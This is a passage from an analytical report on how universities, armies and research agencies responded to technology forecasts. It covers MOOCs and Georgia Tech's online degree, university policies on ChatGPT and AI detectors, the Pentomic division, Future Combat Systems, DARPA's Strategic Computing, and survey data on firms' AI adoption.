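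Every San Jose State student in the remedial course had already failed it once, and earlier research had found that weaker and younger students lose most when a course moves online. The organizers made things worse by hurrying. Hill reports that professors were still writing the courses, at about 400 hours each, while they taught them, so they had little time to notice who was struggling. Some students lacked a reliable computer. Firmin and colleagues found that effort predicted passing better than anything else they measured. Of the students who submitted fewer than the median number of problem sets, 10% passed, compared with 56% of the others. Requiring more submissions wouldn't necessarily have raised the pass rate, though, since students who can't follow the material stop submitting.

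In July 2013 the university paused the partnership for the autumn. The summer results, released a few weeks later, showed higher pass rates. Thrun reported that the team had rewritten much of the material, added hints and support staff, and begun warning students earlier when they fell behind. But the university had also opened enrolment to anyone. Thrun's *Update on our SJSU Plus Summer Pilot* (2013) reports that 53% of the 2,091 summer students already held a degree or other post-secondary qualification, 71% came from outside California, and only 11% were students at a California State University campus. e-Literate's *SJSU Plus Udacity Update* argues that open enrolment may be the real explanation for the higher pass rates.

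According to The Cite, just over two-thirds of the 1,380 students who finished the summer courses passed, but they made up only about 44% of everyone who enrolled. The remedial course, which mattered most to the original plan, improved by six points.

Later work by San Jose State faculty suggests that the problem was with these courses and not with online teaching in general. Laraway, Bathurst and colleagues compared statistics and psychology courses in three formats and found that online courses the university had redesigned had pass rates similar to classroom ones. The pilot did little harm to the university, which enrolled a few hundred students and stopped when the measured results were bad, but it did more harm to the students who failed. By 2016 Thrun was saying he would send his own son to a traditional university (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Udacity Chief Says He Would Send His Son to a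 Traditional University*).

### Who took the free courses

The free courses were tested more fairly, because edX, the non-profit provider that Harvard and MIT founded, let researchers use its records. *The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined every Harvard and MIT course on edX from the platform's start in 2012 to May 2018, covering 565 runs of 261 courses and 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million people.

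In just over half of the registrations (52%), the person never opened the course. The number of new learners peaked at 1.1 million in 2015–16 and then halved. The share of learners who came back for another course the following year fell from 38% of the first year's group to 12% of the 2015–16 group. It fell again for the next group, to 7% according to the article's text or 10% (53,030 of 531,213) according to its data tables.

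Koller's forecast depended on reaching people whom universities did not serve. Instead, nearly all the growth came from the richest countries. Countries that the United Nations rates as very highly developed supplied 59% of enrolments in the first year and 66% in the second. Completion rates did not improve in six years, even among people who had paid for a certificate. Free users may register only to watch two lectures, so a low completion rate among them is weak evidence of failure, but the paying students presumably meant to finish.

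Data from two prestigious universities may not apply to every provider, but the companies' behaviour supports the same conclusion. Coursera, Udacity and edX all introduced paywalls and turned to selling online master's degrees to professionals. Older companies were already in that business, helping universities find and teach students for a share of the fees. Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente conclude that new educational technologies are rarely disruptive, and that institutions instead adapt them to their existing practices.

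### Georgia Tech's master's degree

Udacity had been the first provider to take that route. In May 2013, two months before San Jose State paused its pilot, Georgia Tech announced that it would offer a master's degree in computer science through Udacity for $6,630, with funding from the telecoms company AT&T. It hoped to reach 10,000 students in three years. Inside Higher Ed obtained a copy of the contract.

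Georgia Tech also worked with Udacity, but its programme differed from San Jose State's in almost every other way. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree, and most already had jobs. Online students took the same courses as students on campus, with similar assignments and the same grading standards, and their degrees were not labelled "online". They could watch lectures at any hour, but they had fixed deadlines and supervised exams. Each teaching assistant was responsible for about 50 students. Udacity said it would limit the first year to 200 students so that it could fix problems before expanding, but about 380 started.

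The programme needed large classes to cover its costs. *Can Online Delivery Increase Access to Education?* (Goodman, Melkers and Pallais, 2019) reports that each course initially cost about $300,000 to produce, and that professors received $20,000 for creating a course and $10,000 each time they taught it. The degree took ten courses, so a student paid roughly $700 per course, and it took about 430 enrolments to recover a course's production cost alone. Only an online class could be that large. By autumn 2016 the programme had repaid the department's investment.

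The programme missed its early targets. e-Literate's *Georgia Tech and Udacity MOOC Degree* compared the contract with the results and found that Georgia Tech had assumed 6,287 paying students by autumn 2015 but had 2,789. It had expected about 15% of a cohort to drop out, but 28% of the first one did. AT&T had planned to contribute $2 million and gave at least $3.5 million. According to Georgia Tech, the programme first had more than 10,000 students enrolled at one time in autumn 2020. Enrolling 10,000 students at once is harder than admitting 10,000 over three years, but the forecast was clearly too early.

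The degree survived because it did not depend on an accurate forecast. Outside funding covered the start-up costs, Georgia Tech could raise or lower the intake each term, and the programme broke even at well under half its predicted size. By 2025, Georgia Tech's three online master's programmes had more than 26,000 students, according to its *Open edX Conference 2025* (2025). Over 10,000 people had graduated from the computer science degree by April 2024.

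A large programme can still be a poor one, or can simply take students from other universities. Goodman and colleagues tested the second possibility using the first admissions round. The admissions officer read applications in order of undergraduate grades and stopped after about 500 offers, which put the cut-off at a grade average of 3.26. Nobody had chosen that number in advance and no applicant knew it, so people just above and just below it were otherwise similar. Those above it were about 20 percentage points more likely to be admitted and to enrol. Those just below it were no more likely to enrol elsewhere, and most went without a degree, which suggests that the programme was not merely replacing other degrees.

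Goodman and colleagues estimated that the programme would raise the number of Americans earning computer science master's degrees by about 7% a year. They also report that online students did slightly better than campus students when examiners marked papers without knowing which group had written them, though the online students may have known more to start with. There was no evidence on earnings. The cut-off method also covers only applicants with grades near 3.26 in the first, heavily publicized round.

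*Master's at Scale* (2020), a five-year review, found that the campus degree did not shrink and that retention settled at around 70%. The average online applicant was a 34-year-old American in mid-career, while the average campus applicant was 24 and came from abroad. The programme that came closest to fulfilling Thrun's forecast that online courses would replace universities therefore did not replace the campus degree.

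### Waiting, and the spring of 2020

Universities that waited could copy this design. The University of Illinois opened an online business degree in 2016, priced at about $22,000 and partly inspired by Georgia Tech, and edX began selling master's degrees in 2018. There is little sign that the delay hurt these later entrants.

Early investment in MOOCs had its best chance to prove useful in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed campuses and almost every university began teaching online within weeks. But universities that had never made a MOOC moved online about as quickly as those that had, because they relied on video calls and the course websites they already ran for ordinary classes. A course recorded for 50,000 strangers was little use to a lecturer with 40 students and a syllabus to finish. Staff who had taught online before probably did better than colleagues who had not, but a university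 could have acquired that experience with a handful of courses.

Georgia Tech's own figures show no jump in enrolment in its online computer science degree during the pandemic. The degree had 9,030 students in autumn 2019, after growing about 34% a year since 2015 (Georgia Tech, 2019). It passed 10,000 the following autumn, which took growth of only 11%. The emergency teaching used in the pandemic was a different product, given to students who had chosen a campus. When economists at the US military academy at West Point randomly assigned students to online or classroom versions of a course that autumn, the online students earned lower grades, and the gap was largest among the weakest students.

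Investors were more optimistic after MOOC registrations soared during the 2020 lockdowns. In 2021 the online-degree company 2U agreed to buy edX for $800 million, partly with borrowed money. Demand then fell back, interest rates rose, and in July 2024 2U filed for bankruptcy with more than $900 million of debt. It emerged two months later as a private company owned by its lenders. The purchase was not the only cause, because 2U had lost money every year before it. Harvard and MIT, which had put $60 million into founding edX, directed the proceeds to a non-profit organization. The universities had made a moderate bet on online courses in 2012, and 2U overshot when it bought edX nine years later, after seeing the edX data.

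### Rules, detectors and chatbot contracts

ChatGPT reached universities in the middle of an academic year, and many responded first by changing their rules. Sciences Po in Paris banned it in January 2023 and threatened violators with expulsion. The University of Hong Kong announced a ban the next month, and by the following academic year was giving its staff and students free access to LLMs. Such reversals were defensible, because a one-term ban did almost no harm and gave examiners time to rewrite their papers. Keeping a rule they could not enforce would have been a worse mistake.

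To enforce their rules, many universities turned to software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text, but the software was unreliable and students it wrongly flagged had no way to prove their innocence. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker most of these universities already used, added a detector in April 2023. Vanderbilt University switched it off in August. Turnitin claimed that the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of human work, and Vanderbilt calculated that at this rate it would have wrongly flagged about 750 of the 75,000 papers its students submitted in 2022. OpenAI had withdrawn its own detector in July, after finding that it caught only 26% of machine-written text. Researchers at Stanford found that several detectors classified more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers as machine-written.

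Universities that had given up on bans started buying access to chatbots. In early 2025 California State University, the system to which San Jose State belongs, agreed to pay OpenAI about $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff, or about $1.80 per person per month. Critics objected that the system was facing large budget cuts at the time. The agreement resembles the 2013 pilot more than the purchase of edX, because it was cheap per person and had an end date. Login counts will not show what students learn with ChatGPT, which is the harder question.

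### AI degrees and the flight from computing

In October 2026 Georgia Tech (2026) announced an online master's degree in AI, to open in 2027 with six specialisms, including health and business. It told applicants that the curriculum would change with the technology and the job market. The university has more experience of running such a degree than anyone, but AI is a less settled subject than computer science was in 2013. Gill found that companies had dropped expert systems largely because of managerial failures, such as losing the people who maintained them. A course on AI will likewise go out of date if nobody has time to rewrite it.

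Some universities sell these degrees with forecasts they have not checked. On its web page *Master's in Artificial Intelligence*, for an online degree costing about $10,000, UT Austin tells applicants that the world expects 97 million new AI-related jobs over the next two years. It cites a 2020 World Economic Forum report that forecast 97 million new roles by 2025, in a new division of labour between people and machines, but leaves out that date and the 85 million other roles the report expected to be lost.

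Students have meanwhile acted on a different forecast. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, October 2026) cites National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that undergraduate computing enrolment fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026. Over two years, it fell by 18% and graduate enrolment fell by 27%. Press reports attribute the declines to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs.

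That probably explains part of the fall. Enrolment counts every year group, so if the whole fall had come from new students, the entering class would have shrunk by nearly half. More likely, some existing students changed subject and some unusually large year groups graduated. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, which covers the year before, total bachelor's enrolment fell by 3.1% although the number of new students rose slightly, because so many students graduated. The association also cites visa problems for master's degrees in computer science, where more than half the students come from abroad.

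American universities awarded about 59,000 bachelor's degrees in computing in 2004 and about 38,000 in 2009, after the dot-com crash and a wave of predictions that programming jobs would move overseas. The number did not recover until about 2015, and by then employers had been competing for programmers for years. An 18-year-old who avoided computing in 2005 because of those predictions would have missed a good job market on graduating. The pattern may not repeat with AI, since programmers are now predicted to lose work to a technology that keeps improving.

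| Response to LLMs | What it takes to undo | What anyone can judge by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banning chatbots | An announcement | Cheap, and hard to enforce |
| Detection software | Cancelling a licence, but not the false accusations | A poor purchase in 2023; newer detectors need testing afresh |
| A chatbot contract for everyone | Waiting for it to expire | How many people use it, but not what they learn |
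| A new AI degree | Teaching the students already enrolled until they finish | Applications only; students who start in 2027 will mostly graduate in 2029 or later |
| Students leaving computing | Going back for another degree | The size of the fall; whether they were right will not be clear before about 2030 |

The accounting school's applicants read the same news as its adviser. If they reacted as computing students did in 2026, and enrolment fell by 12% every year, an intake of 200 would drop to about 120 in four years without the university cutting any places. That might be most of the reduction it was considering, so it should look at each year's applications before making any cuts itself.

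## Reorganizing armed forces and state research around a predicted technology

A wrong forecast is harder for an army to recover from than for a university, which can stop admitting students to the wrong degree the next autumn. An army that rebuilds itself for the wrong war has to retrain thousands of officers and replace equipment that took a decade to develop, and it may discover the mistake only when it has to fight. Its leaders can still choose how much of the force to commit to a forecast. They can reorganize all of it, set up a special unit or fund, or keep the old structure and experiment with one part. The US Army tried all three between 1937 and 1957.

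### Trying a design on one division

After the First World War, the U.S. Army's infantry division had nearly 20,000 men. Officers expected motor vehicles, aircraft and better artillery to make the next war more mobile, and they thought such a large division would be too slow for it. They also expected to fight in North America and thought another war in Europe unlikely.

*The U.S. Army Division in the Twentieth Century*, a RAND history, describes how General Malin Craig, the chief of staff, began work on a smaller division in 1936. From 1937 to 1939 a provisional division tested the design, which replaced horses with motor vehicles and removed a layer of command. The first plan had 13,512 men. The general who reported on the trials proposed 11,485, and after large exercises in 1940 the Army settled on 15,245. The structure then lasted until 1956 with few changes, although the officers had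 wrongly expected to fight in North America. The design depended on their correct forecast that armies would move faster, and hardly at all on where they would fight.

In 1940 the Army formed two armoured divisions for its tanks and left its infantry divisions unchanged. German victories had persuaded planners to give each armoured division nearly 400 tanks and very little infantry. These divisions outmanoeuvred their opponents in the summer exercises of 1941, but that autumn antitank units inflicted very heavy simulated losses on them. The Army redesigned the armoured division in 1942 and again in 1943, and the second redesign raised the number of infantrymen per tank from 6.1 to 11.4. Fourteen of the 16 armoured divisions it eventually fielded used the 1943 structure.

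Experiments were unusually easy in those years because the Army could watch a real war in Europe and was growing so fast that new units did not have to replace old ones, advantages that the generals of the 1950s did not have.

### The Pentomic division

President Eisenhower relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, which the Air Force would mostly deliver. The Army's budget fell from $16 billion in 1953 to $9.3 billion by 1961, and over the same years it lost six of its 20 divisions. Its leaders came to believe that small nuclear weapons would decide the next land war and that the enemy would use them too. A division gathered in one place would be an easy target, so units would have to spread out, assemble quickly to attack and scatter again.

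General Maxwell Taylor, the chief of staff, pressed for a division built for nuclear war. The Pentomic division had five battle groups of 1,427 soldiers in place of three regiments. Planners wanted each group to be large enough to fight alone and small enough for the division to survive its loss. The Army cut the infantry division from about 17,700 soldiers to 14,000. According to TIME's *The Pentomic Division*, a report from the period, the Army planned to convert all 18 divisions within two years.

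The earlier trials could not show whether the design would work. In the 1955 exercises, commanders could use only the nuclear strikes already in the script, so nobody learned how such strikes would affect movement. At a Nevada test site, the Army put an armoured force 3,000 metres from a nuclear explosion. The soldiers could open fire within 30 seconds, and the Army took this as early evidence that a battle group could survive.

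Once the divisions existed, their commanders had to direct 16 subordinate units, and the radios of the time could not make up for smaller staffs. The plan depended on speed, but a division had enough armoured carriers and large trucks to move only one battle group at a time. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, reports that leaders soon found the division too light for conventional combat.

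The Army worked on a replacement from 1960 to 1963, according to the Modern War Institute's *The Right Division for the Fight*. Its divisions therefore went through two reorganizations in about seven years. Most of the harm was probably disruption, since the soldiers and much of their equipment were still useful in the next structure.

The war that Taylor's planners predicted has not happened, so their forecast has not been tested. The Army's response was still a mistake. The Korean War, which had ended only in 1953, showed that the Army might have to fight without nuclear weapons, and the Army converted every division before it had fairly tested one.

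The Army's leaders also had other reasons to like the design. Taylor hoped it would win back money and let him keep as many divisions as possible. *The U.S. Army Division* cites the historian Andrew Bacevich's study of the period for the belief that tactical nuclear weapons would let outnumbered American troops win, which gave the Army a claim on nuclear spending. *The Airborne Influence on Atomic Warfare*, a chapter in a history of the Army's airborne generals, argues that these generals were trying to make the whole Army light enough to travel by air. Taylor had commanded an airborne division. When a forecast supports the kind of force its sponsors already prefer, it should be reviewed independently.

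### Britain bets on missiles

Duncan Sandys became Britain's defence minister in January 1957 with instructions to cut spending and manpower substantially. The 1957 Defence White Paper, which he published 11 weeks later, ended conscription and committed Britain to nuclear deterrence. A working party had concluded that the main threats from the air would be ballistic missiles, very fast bombers and pilotless aircraft. The government therefore announced that ground-to-air missiles would "in due course, replace the manned aircraft of Fighter Command". The government also planned to finish the P1, the fighter that became the Lightning, and stop work on anything more advanced.

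Historians' lists of the aircraft that Sandys cancelled are not entirely reliable. The history blog Airminded's *The H-bomber will always get through* names four fighter projects. But in a lecture reported by the Royal Aeronautical Society, the speaker said many publications wrongly include three projects, often to make the White Paper look more damaging than it was. The White Paper also affected civil aviation. Within two months of its publication, officials were pointing out that the defence budget had been paying for much of the research behind civil aircraft.

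The first disappointment was Blue Streak, the ballistic missile Sandys had chosen as Britain's main nuclear weapon. In February 1960 The Spectator called it already obsolete in *Defence* (1960), and ridiculed the government's excuse for continuing, that changing the defence programme too often would be wasteful. Ministers cancelled Blue Streak as a weapon two months later, after spending more than £60 million.

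Britain took longer to abandon the forecast about fighters. Fighter Command survived until 1968, when the Royal Air Force was about to receive Phantom fighters from the United States. The Lightning, which the government had expected to be the last of its kind, stayed in service until 1988. FutureLearn's course on the air force in the Cold War concludes that Britain soon realized it needed missiles and aircraft together. Like the advice to stop training radiologists, the White Paper correctly predicted that a machine would do an important part of the job but wrongly assumed that nobody would be needed for the rest. Reversing the policy took about a decade, partly because Britain had stopped developing the aircraft it turned out to want.

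### Future Combat Systems

At the end of the 1990s, the Army again wanted a force light enough to move by air. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, calls Future Combat Systems (FCS) the largest and most ambitious acquisition the Army had ever planned. The program's planners expected intense wars between states, which troops would have to reach within 96 hours. They also expected sensors and networks to let soldiers see the enemy so clearly that vehicles would need less armour. The Army therefore set out to design a whole brigade from scratch, with crewed vehicles, robots, drones and sensors on one wireless network.

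The only non-negotiable requirement was that each vehicle weigh less than 20 tons and fit inside a C-130 transport aircraft. Some people in the programme thought this limit was unrealistic but saw it as a way to force engineers to be inventive. Experts warned against setting it so close to the C-130's maximum load. By then the Army had promised Congress and the public a force that could deploy very quickly, and found the promise hard to withdraw.

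In 2001 the Army halved the time for deciding what it wanted. When full development began in May 2003, engineers had not analysed most of the requirements to see whether they were technically possible. War games had been meant to raise questions about the concept, but officers came to treat them as proof that it worked. The Army also had too few engineers of its own, so it hired Boeing to run much of the programme and then struggled to judge the company's progress.

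| | 2003 plan | 2005 plan | 2007 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types of equipment, besides the network and the soldier | 14 | 18 | 14 |
| Estimated cost of buying them (2003 dollars) | $59.1 billion | $92.8 billion | $87.5 billion |
| First brigade ready for use | December 2010 | December 2014 | August 2015 |

In December 2007, after more than $11 billion of spending, the first brigade was expected in seven years and eight months, one month longer than the wait forecast in May 2003. Cost estimates also differed widely. In 2006 the programme office put the lifetime cost, including soldiers and upkeep, at $229.5 billion, while the Pentagon's independent cost analysts put it at $295–307 billion. Such large differences weakened support for the programme, although some of the cost growth since 2003 came from equipment the Army had decided to add.

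Meanwhile the Army was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, where RAND found that no available intelligence could substitute for physical protection. Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave this as one reason for cancelling Future Combat Systems (FCS) in April 2009. He also complained that the plan had no role for the heavily protected trucks on which the Pentagon had just spent $25 billion. By then the Army had spent about $14 billion on FCS.

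Ending the programme took less than three months, but the Army needed much longer to recover from it. It kept developing seven pieces of equipment for its infantry brigades, but by 2012 only a few were still in development. It started over on a new infantry vehicle, dropped that in 2014, and still relies on the Bradley, which dates from the early 1980s. It was fortunate to have also bought a stopgap, the Stryker, an armoured vehicle adapted from an existing design. The Stryker reached troops in 2002 and is still in service.

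RAND nevertheless judged the Army's intentions largely correct and praised its attempt to plan for a brigade as a whole. Many of RAND's interviewees had worked on the programme, which may have made its judgement more favourable. The Army set up a brigade in Texas to try out the new equipment only after committing itself to the design, whereas in the 1930s it had set up its trial division first.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

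A government can also act on a forecast by creating a research fund and leaving existing organizations unchanged. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent an extra $1.0 billion on Strategic Computing, a programme to develop machine intelligence, meaning computers that could see, hear, speak and reason. The main account is *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). DARPA commissioned this history but later withdrew its funding, so the account is fairly independent, though Roland and Shiman never gained full access to DARPA's files.

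Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, believed that chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress and could be combined. He pictured a pyramid in which advances in each layer would support the layer above. He did not want to say in advance what would come out at the top, but his director, Robert Cooper, did. As Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* explains, Cooper thought that people outside computing would pay only for concrete military products with dates attached. The final plan included both Kahn's pyramid and Cooper's timetable, and the two men never settled which should take priority.

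| Goal in the 1980s | Result |
|---|---|
| A vehicle that drives itself | Cancelled; work on a related research vehicle continued at Carnegie Mellon University |
| A computer assistant for fighter pilots | Cancelled after producing some useful parts |
| Planning software for naval commanders | Two expert systems that the navy used |
| One general expert system for many tasks | Not achieved |
| Reliable computer vision | Not achieved |
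| Speech recognition and processing of ordinary language | Met or exceeded the goals |
| Computers with many processors working in parallel | Worked, but proved very hard to program for most tasks |

DARPA had considered expert systems and vision the most promising parts of its AI work, but they became its greatest disappointments. The forecast was wrong about which technologies would succeed as well as when. This was especially harmful because the parts of the plan depended on each other, and the vehicle could not drive without vision, however good its computer was.

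The people in charge also kept changing. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts in ten years to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted. By the early 1990s DARPA had dropped the goal of machine intelligence and moved its effort to high-performance computing, meaning very fast machines for scientific calculation. It did not announce that the original programme had failed, and Congress did not ask for an account of the money. The change may well have been sensible, but because nobody examined the failure in public, later planners had little to learn from until the historians finished their work.

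The programme left behind trained researchers, better speech recognition, and a service that let universities have their own chip designs manufactured. Driverless vehicles took far longer than the plan allowed. DARPA returned to them with prize races in the 2000s. DARPA (2026) describes Army engineers using one of DARPA's self-driving heavy vehicles in a demonstration in October 2025, 42 years after Strategic Computing began.

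### Did one planning tool repay the money?

DARPA's defenders often point to DART, a program that helped planners schedule the movement of troops and supplies in the 1991 Gulf War. The popular claim is that DART alone repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI over three decades. Roland and Shiman write more narrowly that DART "is said to" have justified the AI spending within Strategic Computing, and they don't endorse that claim.

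The narrower version is at least plausible. The war cost about $61 billion, and Strategic Computing, of which AI was only a part, cost $1.0 billion, so DART would have repaid the entire programme if it had saved 1.6% of the cost of the war. Shipping and flying an army to the Gulf was expensive enough that a better schedule could have saved that much. To show that it did, someone would have to estimate what planners would have achieved with their older methods. This is harder than counting the faulty orders that Digital Equipment's expert system prevented, because nobody can rerun the war with the old schedules.

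Even if the claim is true, it does not show that the 1983 forecast was right. DARPA added DART while the programme was under way, and it was not one of the three applications Cooper had used to promote the programme. The episode is better evidence for funding many lines of research and building on whichever succeed, which is closer to what Kahn had wanted.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Strategic Computing was partly a reaction to a Japanese forecast. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up an institute to develop a new kind of computer over about ten years. The machines would run many processors in parallel and use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that the project received ¥54.15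 billion, about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers.

The institute built working parallel machines, but they did not lead to the new computer industry that foreign observers had feared. Ordinary computers improved quickly and ran the software customers already had. The project wound down between 1992 and 1995.

Whether the Fifth Generation project failed depends on its purpose. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reject the criticism that it produced nothing commercial, arguing that it was meant as basic research for the benefit of the international community. That purpose is hard to reconcile with the alarm the project caused abroad, although the alarm may have reflected American fears more than Japanese promises. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised its demonstration that one logical framework could serve for designing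 both machines and software. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the most valuable part was the planning, which brought Japan's leading experts together to agree on a view of the future. Both reviewers worked in related research, so they were judging ideas they already found interesting, and neither compliment concerns the computers that the ministry had set out to build.

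Japan's project was an overshoot on a small scale. Japan committed a modest sum and a few dozen engineers at a time to one technical approach, and let the work end roughly on schedule. It did not reorganize its computer companies around logic programming. The forecast also helped persuade the US Congress to fund Strategic Computing, a programme costing more than twice as much. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. They give Strategic Computing some of the credit, along with many other programmes and companies, and note that Japan was heading in the wrong direction anyway.

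### Small drones

FCS also included drones, which armies later found they had too few of. When the Army cut the programme in 2007 to save money, it protected crewed vehicles, where it had overshot, at the expense of drones. It kept all eight types of crewed vehicle but reduced its order for the smallest of four classes of drone and demoted the next two to optional goals, though it ordered more of the largest.

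The Army already used thousands of small reconnaissance drones by then and did not doubt that they worked, but it underestimated how cheap they would become and how many units would want them. Companies that sold drones to hobbyists and photographers, outside military procurement, drove the price down to a few hundred dollars. Islamic State fighters were using these drones in Iraq by 2016. Ukraine began making drones in very large numbers after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. By its government's count, it made more than a million in 2024, the same year it created a separate branch of its armed forces to operate them.

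In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth acknowledged that American units did not have the small drones that modern battlefields require. Before 2022 the evidence came mostly from insurgents and smaller wars, so nobody could have been sure of the scale on which a larger war would use drones. But an army could have bought several thousand cheap drones in 2018 and given them to a few brigades for far less than Future Combat Systems (FCS) had cost. An undershoot is a response error when a hedge this small is available and nobody buys it.

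Planners could make the opposite mistake with Ukraine's drones. Ukraine has used them in one war, mostly along slow-moving fronts, and both sides keep finding ways to jam drones. A force rebuilt entirely around the drones of 2024 could be as specialized as the Pentomic division.

### Reorganizations still under way

In March 2020, the US Marine Corps under General David Berger published a reorganization plan called Force Design 2030. Berger expected sensors and long-range missiles to make large formations too easy to find and hit in a war with China, so small groups of marines would have to operate from scattered coastal positions. The plan eliminated the Corps's tanks, cut its batteries of towed guns from 21 to 5 and removed three of its 24 infantry battalions. Berger did not expect a larger budget, so he used the savings to pay for missiles, drones and sensors.

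A group of retired generals campaigned publicly against the plan, arguing that the Corps was giving up weapons it would need in other wars before replacements existed. Berger's supporters replied that a service with a fixed budget cannot buy new equipment without giving up the old. The war in Ukraine has given both sides arguments, since the destruction of many tanks supports the plan and the importance of ordinary artillery supports its critics.

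Force Design closely resembles the 1956 reorganization, since in both cases a service under pressure over its role scattered its forces to survive a predicted weapon. But the Marine Corps is a small part of the American armed forces, and the Army has kept its tanks, so for the country as a whole the plan is closer to a large experiment. The Corps has revised some of its numbers after exercises, but if the critics are right, it will need years to train new tank crews and gunners. No one can tell whether the plan is an overshoot until it is clear what kind of war the marines have to fight.

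Replicator, a special effort inside the Pentagon, had an aim that was easier to check because it came with a number and a date. In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised to field several thousand inexpensive autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, at a cost of about $1 billion over two years. By the deadline in August 2025, press reports put the number in the hundreds. The Pentagon then moved the work to a new group attached to Special Operations Command. Although it missed its target, Replicator cost much less than FCS had.

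The Pentagon has also repeatedly reorganized its AI offices. It set up a joint AI centre in 2018, merged it into a new chief digital and AI office in 2022, and put that office under its research chief in August 2025. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy in which he ordered the department to put AI first and listed a few leading projects. Each move may have had good reasons, but the frequent changes recall Strategic Computing, whose managers rarely stayed long enough to see their plans through.

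The Army began restructuring in May 2025, when Hegseth ordered it to equip every division with drones by the end of 2026 and to introduce AI-driven command and control at its larger headquarters by 2027. The Army also merged the command responsible for future equipment, which it had created only in 2018, with the one responsible for training and doctrine. The merger could help with a problem from Future Combat Systems (FCS), where the officers who wrote the requirements had too little contact with the engineers who knew what was possible.

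Some of this change started with trials. In 2024 the Army gave three brigades new drones, vehicles and communications equipment and let them reorganize as they learned. It had used a provisional division in a similar way in the 1930s, testing it for two years before the rest of the Army followed. This time, the order covering every division came about a year after the trials began.

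## Estimating how often institutions overshoot

An estimate of how often institutions overshoot has to include uneventful cases as well as well-known ones like the Pentomic division and Future Combat Systems. Historians write about such programmes partly because they went wrong, and few people write about an army that bought the right amount of equipment. These two examples therefore don't show that armies usually overshoot.

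### Choosing the cases before knowing the outcomes

A base rate is the share of comparable past cases that turned out a certain way. Suppose the university wants to know what share of universities that closed a degree because of a technology forecast were wrong to do so. It could take an accreditor's list of every degree closed between 2005 and 2015, pick out the closures that universities attributed to such a forecast at the time, and only then look up what happened to graduate hiring. This would work better than asking colleagues for examples, because they will remember the embarrassing ones. Gill also started from a list made before the outcomes were known when he traced expert systems from a 1987 catalogue and found about a third still thriving in 1992.

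The researcher also has to set the date of judgement in advance. Georgia Tech's forecast of 10,000 online students had clearly failed by 2016, but the programme exceeded that number in 2020. According to *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (2026), about 13 years passed between Robert Solow's remark about the missing productivity gains from information technology and a consensus among economists on the matter. One reasonable rule is to apply the 30% margin that Fye and colleagues used, which means judging a five-year forecast after six and a half years. Judging after 18 months may catch projects at the bottom of their J-curves and so overcount failures.

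The measure also has to stay the same. The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. Until autumn 2025 it asked about use "in producing goods or services", and then about use in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that reported use jumped from about 10% to 17% as a result. A forecast that at least 15% of firms would use AI by the end of 2025 was therefore wrong by the old question and right by the new one. In October 2026 the bureau changed the wording again, replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order (Willison, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, 2026).

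For each case, the researcher can then ask whether the forecast came true, whether it did so on time, and whether the response was too large, too early or too hard to undo. The answers often differ. XCON took longer than DEC's managers hoped to get 90% of orders right, but the investment was still sound. Ideally, one person would judge the response from documents written at the time, and another would record the outcome. Otherwise the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found will affect judgments of the response.

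### Firms' forecasts of their own AI use

The best direct measure comes from a July 2026 paper by Highfill and Samuels, two economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). *AI Expectations and Outcomes* compares the AI use that businesses told the Census Bureau they expected with the use that businesses reported six months later. On average, firms' predictions came within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*. Adoption was at first slower than expected, then briefly faster, and recently close to what firms had predicted.

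Figures from the same survey show how this developed.

| When firms were asked | Using AI at the time | Expected to use it within six months | Using it about six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 (first wording) | 3.8% | 6.5% | about 5% |
| Start of 2025 (first wording) | about 7% | about 9% | about 9% |
| Late 2025 (second wording) | 18% | 21–22% | just over 21% |
| Spring 2026 (second wording) | up to 20% | up to 23% | 24.6% |

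The first row comes from the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023), and the second from *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note. For late 2025, the 22% expectation comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and the result from TechInformed's coverage of the study. The spring expectations come from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the October result from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultant Kent Applied that reproduces the survey data.

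An average error of 2 points would have been about half of all AI use in 2023. A better test than average error is whether firms' forecasts beat a forecast of no change. In autumn 2023 they did slightly worse, missing by about 1.5 points when a forecast of no change would have missed by 1.2. In late 2025 firms missed by less than one point, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 3.

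Highfill and Samuels call this a learning curve but want a longer series before confirming it. Alternatively, steady growth may be easier to predict. The spring 2026 result is a reason for some caution, since use exceeded even the highest expectation.

TechInformed reports that firms in 2023 expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter over six months, but it grew by 14%. The Census Bureau's figures imply a larger expected rise, of about 70%. The two sources may average the surveys differently, but firms overestimated the growth in both.

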